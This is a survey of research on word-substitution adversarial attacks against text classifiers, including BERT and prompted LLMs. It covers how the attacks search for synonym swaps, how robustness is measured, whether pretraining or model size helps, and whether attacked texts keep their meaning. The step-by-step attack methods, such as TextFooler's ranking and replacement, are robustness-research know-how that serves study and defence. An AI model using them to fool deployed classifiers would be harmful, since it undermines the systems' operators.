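# Pretraining, model size and the robustness of text classifiers to word-substitution attacks

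## How word-substitution attacks work and how robustness to them is measured

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or technology for a news item. A word-substitution attack replaces words in the text with near-synonyms, chosen to change the classifier's answer without changing the text's meaning. Replacing one word can be enough. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

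Many classifiers now start with pretraining, in which developers train the whole network to predict text from a large corpus before training it on labelled examples of the task. Pretraining on billions of words, or using a large enough network, might make a classifier treat "found" and "discovered" alike. If neither protects it against word substitutions, developers still need adversarial training, which means training the classifier on inputs altered to raise its loss (the number that measures how wrong its answers are) until it answers them correctly.

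### The attack

Write a text as x = w1 … wL, a sequence of L words with the correct label y, and write f(x) for the classifier's answer. For every word w the attacker has a substitution set S(w), a list of allowed replacements that includes w itself. Starting from a text with f(x) = y, the attacker looks for a text x′ = w′1 … w′L that meets four conditions:

- each w′i comes from S(wi);
- at most R of the L words differ from the original;
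- Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim scores how close the two texts are in meaning and ε is a floor;
- f(x′) ≠ y.

The cap R follows *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), and the similarity floor follows *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021). *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) adds a query budget, which limits how many times the attacker may submit a text to the classifier.

Substitution sets usually come from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another. Ordinary vectors place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words appear in much the same sentences, so attackers tend to use "counter-fitted" vectors, which place antonyms further apart. Jia and colleagues take up to eight of a word's nearest neighbours among these vectors and discard any that make the sentence too improbable under a language model. Other researchers allow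 fifty neighbours. Many of these neighbours may not be true synonyms, since *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that valid replacements are scarce.

A classifier that treated all neighbouring words as one word to defend against these attacks would be unable to distinguish some words with opposite meanings, because each neighbour has neighbours of its own and the resulting chains link them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would fall into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

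Most attacks compute Sim by turning the original and altered texts into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Li and colleagues require a score of at least 0.84, and Chen and colleagues require at least 0.9. The score only roughly approximates a human reader's judgment, but attacks use it because an automatic search has to compute similarity thousands of times.

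A long text has too many variants to check them all. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) put the average number of combinations for film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset, at 6¹⁰⁸, which is what 108 words with six options each would produce. That is about 10⁸⁴, and a machine testing a billion variants a second would need more than 10⁶⁷ years. Jia and colleagues use stricter rules and still count a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

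Attackers can try every combination of word substitutions when the texts are short enough, as they are in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers usually change only the hypothesis, for which Dong and colleagues give an average of 6.5⁴, or about 1,800, combinations.

### What the attacker can see

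On long texts, every attack searches only some of the possible combinations of word substitutions, and the attacker's access to the classifier determines what guides the search. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) group attacks by this access in *Learning to Attack*.

A gradient-based attacker has the whole network and can compute how the loss would respond to a small shift in each word vector. *HotFlip* (2017) is an early example, built for swapping characters and adaptable to words. A score-based attacker sees only the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. This is still a good guide: the attacker changes a word, watches the probability of the correct label drop, and keeps the changes that hurt most. TextFooler, a widely used attack from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works with scores. A decision-based attacker sees only the final label, and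 so gets no sign of progress until the answer flips. (Zang and colleagues also list blind attackers, who see nothing at all and mostly do badly.)

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's predicted label. The attack first swaps random words for synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. It then restores original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidate texts, searches for the version closest in meaning to the original.

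They trained BERT, a pretrained network that Google released in 2018, to classify IMDB reviews. The attack cut its accuracy from about 90% to 1.1%. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's output probabilities, left accuracy at 13.6% on the same 1,000 reviews. A better search can therefore more than make up for having less access to the classifier.

Access to gradients can also help an attacker a great deal. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give every position in the text a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They feed the network the average of the word vectors weighted by these probabilities, adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, and then sample words from the result. On AG News, a dataset of news items in four categories, this cut BERT's accuracy from 94 or 95% to 2.5%, while an earlier score-based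 attack had reduced it to 10.6%. The two attacks differ in more than access to gradients, because Guo and colleagues also replace fixed substitution sets with penalties for texts that read badly or drift in meaning, which changes the words the attacker can choose from.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to change them, and a text it got wrong from the start counts as wrong here as well. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Any two of these give the remaining one:

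attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 news items from AG News. BERT labelled 942 correctly before the attack (94.2% accuracy) and 125 after it (12.5%). The attack made BERT mislabel 817 of those 942 items, a success rate of 86.7%.

In practice the sum may be slightly off. Li and colleagues, for instance, measure clean accuracy on the full test set but run their attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. A bigger problem is that papers define the success rate differently. Chen and colleagues divide by the number of texts the classifier initially got right, as above. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and every test text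 yields one adversarial example, the success rate is 50% by the definition used here and 60% by the other.

The success rate and the accuracy under attack can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. If an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 45% and another's from 80% to 40%, the first classifier has the higher accuracy under attack, but the attack has the higher success rate against it (52.6% against 50%).

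An attack searches only some of a text's allowed variants, so it may miss one that the classifier gets wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier gets right in every allowed variant. BERT's 13.6% on IMDB was such a bound, and the label-only attack showed how loose it was. A lower bound requires certified robustness, a proof that no allowed combination of substitutions changes the classifier's answer on a given text. The share of test texts with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and true robust accuracy lies between it and accuracy under attack.

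### The classifiers

The oldest designs in these experiments are the LSTM and the CNN. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides small filters over the text to detect phrases that help indicate its class. Jin and colleagues used filters that cover three, four and five words. Both designs are small, and developers train them directly on the labelled examples.

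The classifiers "without pretraining" do use pretrained word vectors, but the layers that combine words to classify the text are not pretrained. Jin and colleagues give their LSTM and CNN vectors from GloVe, a method that derives them from word statistics, in this case across six billion words of Wikipedia and news text. Maheshwary and colleagues and Jia and colleagues also use GloVe. These networks therefore start with a fair amount of information about which words resemble each other, which is arguably what a synonym attack tests.

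An encoder such as BERT turns a text into vectors, on which developers build a classifier. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained network further on labelled examples of the task. The common BERT-base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. RoBERTa is a later model with BERT's design and a better pretraining method, and DistilBERT is a smaller model based on BERT.

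Large language models, which generate text and can have billions of parameters, serve as classifiers in two ways. Developers can fine-tune them like an encoder, or use them as prompted classifiers, which are given an instruction asking for the label and no training on the task. Chen and colleagues attack Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, both fine-tuned and prompted, alongside a CNN, an LSTM and DistilBERT.

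### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Dong and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training in a general form. With the network's parameters θ spelled out, it reads:

min over θ of E over (x, y) ~ D [ max over x̂ ∈ B(x) of L(θ; x, x̂, y) ]

In this formula, B(x) is the set of altered versions of the text x that the rules allow, and x̂ is one of them. L is the loss, which grows as the predictions of the network with parameters θ move away from the correct label y. Dong and colleagues let the loss depend on the network's outputs for both the original and the altered text. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who picks the altered version with the highest loss. E averages this highest loss over pairs (x, y) of text and label drawn from D, the distribution that the training examples come from. The outer "min" represents training, which adjusts θ to make that average as small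 as possible.

Ordinary training has the same outer part but no inner part. The inner part is hard to compute because it requires finding the worst of perhaps 10⁸⁴ variants of each text, and finding it again whenever θ changes. Jia and colleagues needed over three hours to run a genetic search against one CNN on 1,000 reviews, and they ruled out such a search at each training step as too slow. Every practical method therefore approximates the inner part. Some substitute actual words found by a quick search, while embedding-space adversarial training shifts the word vectors along the loss gradient and never produces a readable text. Because the classifier is trained against only an approximation of the attacker, a different search may still fool it.

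### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing an LSTM's accuracy under attack with BERT's does little to isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two networks also differ in architecture and size. The cleanest test of pretraining would train one architecture twice on the same task, once from pretrained parameters and once from random ones. A test of size needs models from one family that share the same design and pretraining text.

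Robustness should be judged alongside clean accuracy. A classifier that labels every input "positive" is immune to any attack and scores 50% under attack on a balanced test set, far above BERT's 13.6%, but it is not robust in a useful sense. Clean accuracy also matters in practice because robust training can lower it, as Jia and colleagues found with their CNN.

The length of the texts and the number of labelled examples both affect robustness. Longer texts give the attacker more possible substitutions to search. Jin and colleagues had 9,000 training reviews in one sentiment dataset and 560,000 in another, and pretraining might well help more with the smaller one.

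Results also depend on the attack budget, which covers the share of words the attacker may change, the size of the substitution sets, the minimum similarity and the number of queries. Li and colleagues complain that earlier papers set these limits almost at will. For TextFooler run against BERT on IMDB reviews, Jin and colleagues report 13.6% accuracy under attack, Ye and colleagues 20.1%, and Li and colleagues 10.3%. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the classifiers. To get comparable numbers, Li and colleagues cap the changes at 30% of the words for news items and 10% for the much longer film reviews, allow 50 synonyms per word, and limit queries to 50 times the length of the text.

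A robustness ranking based on a single attack is unreliable, because a different attack can reverse it even with the same query budget. Chen and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on short film-review sentences, each with 1,000 queries. HQAAttack had a success rate of 43.8% against DistilBERT and 18.5% against the prompted Qwen2.5, which makes the large model look far more robust. LimeAttack reversed the order, with success rates of 31.6% against DistilBERT and 47.2% against Qwen2.5.

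For defended classifiers, it also matters whether the defender knew the attacker's substitution sets during training. Several defences assume this knowledge. Li and colleagues give the attacker and defender different sets, arguing that real defenders can't choose which synonyms an attacker will use.

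## TextFooler against CNN, LSTM and BERT classifiers

When Jin and colleagues built TextFooler in 2019, almost nobody had attacked a BERT text classifier. They tested the attack on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT across five datasets, and BERT kept the most accuracy on all five. This result is the starting point for comparing pretrained classifiers with older ones.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler starts by ranking the words of a text X by importance. It deletes each word wi in turn and measures how far F_Y, the probability of the correct label Y, falls:

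I(wi) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wi)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

The attack works down this ranking and does the following for each word:

1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
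2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that push the sentence-similarity score below a floor.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, if any does, and moves to the next word.

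The search is greedy. It never goes back to an earlier word, so it can miss combinations that would have worked.

Jin and colleagues include the film-review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They print only the original and final versions, so the probabilities and the order of swaps here are invented. Suppose the LSTM gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. TextFooler deletes each of the twelve words in turn and finds that deleting "contrived" causes the largest drop. It then removes the stop words "the", "in", "are" and "from" from the list of words to replace. Of the acceptable neighbours of "contrived", "engineered" lowers the probability the most, to 0.80. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.60. Replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers it to 0.45, and the prediction becomes "positive". The attack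 has changed three of the twelve words, and most readers would still call the sentence negative.

TextFooler's released code differs from its published description. TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements the attack, uses a minimum word similarity of 0.5 because its developers found that value in the code instead of 0.7. They also found that the code does not divide the angle between two sentence vectors by π. This makes the sentence filter much stricter, because a minimum similarity of 0.5 then allows angles of only up to about 29 degrees instead of 90. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence filter for texts shorter than 15 words.

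When Jin and colleagues removed this filter, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on single sentences from film reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI, where the hypotheses average eight words.

### Results on five datasets

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Besides IMDB and AG News, they used MR (single sentences from film reviews), Yelp (reviews of businesses) and a fake-news dataset (telling real articles from fabricated ones). The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack. Its last two columns list results for the CNN, the LSTM and BERT, in that order.

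| Dataset (average words) | CNN | LSTM | BERT | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 14.3 / 14.9 / 16.7 | 123 / 126 / 166 |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 3.5 / 5.1 / 6.1 | 524 / 666 / 1,134 |
| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 8.3 / 10.6 / 13.9 | 487 / 629 / 827 |
| AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 15.2 / 18.6 / 22.0 | 228 / 273 / 357 |
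| Fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.0 / 10.1 / 11.7 | 3,367 / 3,343 / 4,403 |

After the attack, BERT's accuracy is 3 to 13 points higher than the LSTM's. On IMDB, BERT's higher clean accuracy explains little of this gap, which grows from 1.1 points before the attack to 13.3 points after it. But the attack still makes BERT misclassify 80 to 93% of the texts it had classified correctly, depending on the dataset.

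All three networks are comparatively robust on fake news detection. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the task, because TextFooler easily makes a real article look fake to the classifier but rarely makes a fake one look real.

TextFooler also needs more queries and more word changes to fool BERT. On IMDB, it uses about 215 queries to rank the words, one for each deletion, whichever classifier it attacks. It then uses roughly 310 queries to test replacements against the CNN, 450 against the LSTM and 920 against BERT. It changes about 13 words in an average review to fool BERT, compared with 11 for the LSTM and 8 for the CNN.

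The extra changes also take the text further from the original. On AG News the average similarity score is 0.76 for attacks on the CNN and 0.57 for attacks on BERT. Some of the "successes" against BERT may therefore be texts whose meaning has changed. (Human judges mostly gave attacked MR sentences their original label, but those sentences came from attacks on the LSTM.)

On sentence pairs, BERT's lead is smaller or absent. Jin and colleagues compared it with two LSTM-based networks, InferSent and ESIM, and changed only the hypotheses. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% for BERT, from 84.3% to 3.5% for InferSent and from 86.5% to 5.1% for ESIM. The attack needed about 60 queries and one or two changed words. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, accuracy under attack was 9.6% for BERT, 7.7% for ESIM and 6.7% for InferSent.

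Synonym attacks are hard to evaluate on entailment because a small change in wording can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows from a premise about a running kid. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl", the hypothesis no longer follows, so the classifier is right to change its answer.

### How much the gap depends on the attack

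Much of the accuracy that BERT keeps under TextFooler is due to the limits of TextFooler's search. Under the stronger, label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 1.1%. Its lead over an LSTM could therefore be at most 1.1 points under that attack, compared with 13 points under TextFooler.

The rules for choosing replacement words affect an attack's success at least as much as the search method does. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tested a greedy search against BERT on Yelp reviews. The search ranked words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and only the source of the replacements and the filters varied. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of texts with counter-fitted neighbours, 54.3% with synonyms from WordNet (a hand-built dictionary of word senses) and 91.9% with HowNet (a database that describes words by their units of meaning).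 TextFooler also uses counter-fitted neighbours, but with its looser filters it succeeded on about 93% of the Yelp reviews that BERT had classified correctly. These differences are far larger than any gap between BERT and the LSTM in the table above.

BERT withstood most substitutions when Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random, while changing the same share of the text and choosing the replacements as before. It kept 68.3% accuracy on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack.

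*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports the same pattern for fully random substitutions. An attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of IMDB texts, but for 90.66% of texts, random substitutions left BERT's answer unchanged with a probability above 0.9. Most texts therefore have some combination of substitutions that fools BERT, but such combinations are a small share of the possible ones.

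### Retraining and transfer

Jin and colleagues also tried a simple form of adversarial training. They attacked BERT on training texts from MR and SNLI and added the altered versions it misclassified, with their correct labels, to the training set. They trained BERT on this larger set and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change 21.0% of the words in an MR sentence, up from 16.7%.

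The 7.2-point gain on MR came from a single round of added examples and is nearly as large as the 8.4-point gap between BERT and the LSTM on that dataset. However, Jin and colleagues do not report the retrained network's clean accuracy, so it is unknown whether the gain came with a loss there. The added examples also target the old network's weaknesses, and retraining may have created new ones.

They then tested transfer, that is, whether a text that fools one network also fools another, and found that it usually didn't. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM and 90.2% of those that had fooled the CNN. Jin and colleagues conclude that attacks on BERT, the most accurate network, transfer best, but their results give little support for this. The CNN correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT but only 74.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM,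 so the attacks on the LSTM transferred better. On SNLI, attacks on BERT fooled ESIM more often than attacks on InferSent did, but they fooled InferSent less often than attacks on ESIM did.

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested whether texts altered to fool one of 63 networks also fooled the others. Texts made against BERT models transferred slightly worse than those made against other models. BERT models were also hard to fool with texts made against other models. On AG News, texts made against LSTMs fooled CNNs 35.3% of the time and BERT models 19.0% of the time.

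Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why BERT resists adversarial texts made against other models: it is pretrained, and it splits rarer words into pieces, whereas the LSTMs and CNNs mostly take whole words as input. But pretraining isn't necessary for this kind of resistance. In their experiments, networks that read text letter by letter, with no pretraining, misclassified only 21 to 22% of the texts made against word-based networks. Resistance to texts made against other models also offers little protection against an attacker who can query BERT directly.

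### Replacements from a masked language model

TextFooler looks up neighbours for each word in isolation, which can produce substitutes that don't fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", for example, a synonym list may offer "broke" for "poor". Two attacks published in 2020 instead take their candidates from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. Both use BERT, which is a masked language model, to attack BERT classifiers.

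*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it gives BERT the unmasked sentence and takes the most probable predictions at each position. It leaves the word visible because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. One pass through BERT supplies candidates for the entire text. For words that BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and keeps the most fluent. On sentiment tasks it also filters out antonyms, since a masked language model does not separate them from synonyms.

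BERT-Attack beat TextFooler on all four text-classification datasets in the comparison. On IMDB, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% using 454 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% using 1,134. BERT-Attack did worse on SNLI hypotheses, leaving accuracy at 7.4% compared with TextFooler's 4.0%, perhaps because such short sentences provide little context for predicting a word.

Li, Ma and colleagues also used BERT-Attack on an LSTM, which kept 10.2% accuracy on IMDB, almost as much as BERT. BERT-Attack is probably weak against LSTMs, since TextFooler had already cut an LSTM with the same clean accuracy to 0.3%. On Yelp, BERT-Attack left the LSTM with only 1.1% and BERT with 5.1%.

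The same experiments give an early hint that larger models are slightly more robust. BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, kept 12.4% accuracy under attack on IMDB and 8.2% on Yelp. BERT-base kept 11.4% and 5.1%, so the larger model's advantage was 1.0 point on IMDB and 3.1 points on Yelp.

The other attack, from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), hides the word it will replace, takes BERT's 50 best guesses, and keeps those with the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. Other versions of BAE insert new words next to existing ones, alone or combined with replacements. These are often stronger attacks, but they go beyond word substitution.

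On MR, the replacement-only version left the CNN with 20.8% accuracy, the LSTM with 24.2% and BERT with 44.1%. Part of BERT's lead may come from the attack. The network that proposes the words starts from the same parameters as the BERT classifier, and Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that its proposals therefore disturb the classifier less. TextFooler has no such connection to BERT, and in their tests it left BERT with 30.7% and the LSTM with 25.5%, a much smaller gap.

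On some of Garg and Ramakrishnan's other datasets, BERT was no more accurate under attack than the older networks. On MPQA, a set of short opinion phrases, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 36.2%, compared with 48.5% for the LSTM and 48.8% for the CNN. BERT also came last on small sets of Amazon and Yelp sentences, but each has only 100 test sentences, so one sentence changes the result by a point. MPQA has 1,060 test phrases, so the 12-point gap there is unlikely to be due to chance. The word vectors may explain it, because the LSTM and CNN were given counter-fitted vectors, the type TextFooler uses to find synonyms, and so started out with synonyms close together.

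### Architecture, size and pretraining

Garg and Ramakrishnan found BERT more robust overall, "possibly due to its large size and pre-training". Neither their data nor those of Jin and colleagues can test this explanation, because BERT differs from the older networks in pretraining, size, architecture and how it splits words, and any of these differences could produce the gap. The filters in Jin and colleagues' CNN have about 240,000 parameters, while BERT has 110 million. BERT is also a transformer, which uses self-attention to let each word's vector draw directly on those of all the others.

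Two experiments come closer to separating them by adding a small transformer without pretraining. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer version of BERT from random parameters and compared it with an LSTM and the pretrained BERT on Yelp reviews. Their attacks could change only one word. They used 100 reviews that all three networks had classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't affect the results. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. Their three-layer transformer had a clean accuracy of 82.1%, almost the same as the LSTM's 81.7%, while BERT reached 92.7%. The table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers mean a more robust classifier.

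| Attack | LSTM | Small transformer, no pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word from a synonym list (Hsieh and colleagues) | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| One word, greedy choice (Hsieh and colleagues) | 78% | 53% | 50% |
| Genetic search over synonyms (Zhang and colleagues) | 60% | 73% | 41% |
| BAE (Zhang and colleagues) | 68.3% | 74.3% | 61.5% |

The two studies' results conflict on whether self-attention improves robustness. The small transformer is more robust than the LSTM in both rows from Hsieh and colleagues, but less robust in both rows from Zhang and colleagues. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that self-attention itself makes a network more robust, with or without pretraining, but in their own tests, an attack that replaced the word with the lowest attention score fooled the small transformer 32% of the time and the LSTM 16%.

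Their greedy attack is also a poor test of synonym robustness, because it limits the change in the sentence's vector but does not require a synonym. One text it produced was "absolutely great soluble!" Human raters gave the correct label to only 52.1% of the texts made to fool the LSTM and 68.8% of those made to fool BERT.

Hsieh and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical argument. In self-attention, the score that decides how much word i draws on word j is

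s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where x_i and x_j are the word vectors and W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training. If an attacker shifts a single word vector x_j by Δx, then for every other word i only one score changes, by x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx. If the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the expected size of this change is at most Cδ/√d, where δ bounds the length of Δx and C is the product of the norms of the two matrices. With many dimensions, most words barely notice the substitution. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, each state depends on the one before it, so a change to one word alters every later state.

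The bound covers one layer and assumes evenly spread vectors, but real word vectors cluster by meaning, and a change can spread through BERT-base's 12 layers. Hsieh and colleagues did measure a smaller effect in BERT, where one substitution changed the internal vectors by 56% of their length on average, compared with 83% in the LSTM. However, their BERT was pretrained, so this measurement can't show that self-attention was responsible.

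Studies of machine translation disagree in the same way. Hsieh and colleagues tried to force a chosen word into a translation and succeeded with 27.5% of sentences against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), however, reports that swapping words for near neighbours damaged transformers more. Across three language pairs, translation quality fell by 19 to 21% for word-based transformers and by 15 to 16% for LSTMs.

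The evidence is more consistent for BERT, which had the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table. A poster by Chen, Ji and Evans, *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, also found BERT harder to fool than an LSTM of similar clean accuracy. But this lead depends on starting from the original test sentences. Zhang and colleagues also searched for sentences that differed from a test sentence by at most six words, not necessarily with the same meaning, and in which a single synonym swap would change the model's answer. They found one for 98.7% of test sentences with BERT and 99.5% with the LSTM.

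BERT was more robust to ordinary synonym attacks than the small transformers, which suggests that pretraining, size or both help. The two experiments don't show which, because BERT has four times as many layers as either small transformer and is twelve times as wide as the one used by Zhang and colleagues.

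## Whether attacked texts keep their meaning

An attack exposes an error only if the original label still fits the altered text. If the swaps turn a positive review into a negative one, the classifier should change its answer. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue that most attacks fail this test, estimating that 96 to 99% of the successful attacks they analysed changed the text's meaning. That would make accuracy under attack a poor measure of BERT's weaknesses.

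### Rating single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, then attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and has no similarity filter. The researchers showed paid online workers 100 substitutions from each attack, with the changed word highlighted in a short fragment of the text. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the fragment's meaning.

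TextFooler's substitutions had the highest average rating for preserving meaning, but at 3.47 it was still below the neutral score of 4. Just 24% of them averaged above 5, the score for "somewhat agree", compared with 3% for BAE. Ratings of this kind depend heavily on the instructions. In a trial run of a similar task, with word pairs shown on their own, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a warning that used this pair.

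Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two words, 1.4% with three and less than one in a million with ten. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid.

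The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but think the formula, if anything, overestimates the share of valid attacks, because readers probably grow less tolerant as the changes add up. It could also underestimate that share, because if valid substitutions cluster in certain texts, more texts will contain only valid ones than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a text's substitutions are either all valid or all invalid, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

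### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Jin and colleagues got much better ratings for TextFooler. They asked two native English speakers to judge 100 attacked sentences from MR and 100 attacked texts from SNLI. The judges' labels for the attacked and original versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated each attacked text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

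These judges saw whole sentences, where one odd word matters less than in a highlighted fragment. The question also differed, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people may call two texts "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. When they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 that means "agree". The classifiers differed too, as Jin and colleagues' MR sentences came from attacks on an LSTM.

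But the disagreement is probably mainly because a text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. For TextFooler's texts they were right 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than for the originals. But when participants compared attacked texts with their originals, they rated TextFooler's 2.47 for preserving meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4.

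| Attack | Substitutions rated above 5 of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Attacks estimated valid (Hauser and colleagues) | Attacked texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
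| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but support different conclusions about TextFooler. It often changes a review's meaning but usually not its sentiment, which is all the classifier has to detect. For BAE, the objection holds on either measure, because 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels, so many of the errors it caused in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments may not have been real errors.

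Replacing even one word with a synonym can change the label people would give a text. Zhang and colleagues found a sentence vulnerable to such a swap close to almost every test sentence, then asked people to judge 100 of their attacks. The swap left the perceived sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the vulnerable ones.

### Why filters miss bad substitutions

Attacks draw on lists that contain few real synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made when attacking BERT on AG News. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, while 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, PWWS could replace "recommend" with "urge". The counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses did worse, with an average of 0.22 synonyms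 in the right sense among a word's 30 nearest neighbours. This way of counting is strict, because WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" as used in the example, though a reader would surely accept "endorse" too.

Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with their antonyms lowered the sentence-similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms, so a filter based on that score can miss substitutions that change the meaning. TextFooler also applies this filter loosely, comparing each new version of the text with the previous one, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original instead, and kept the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

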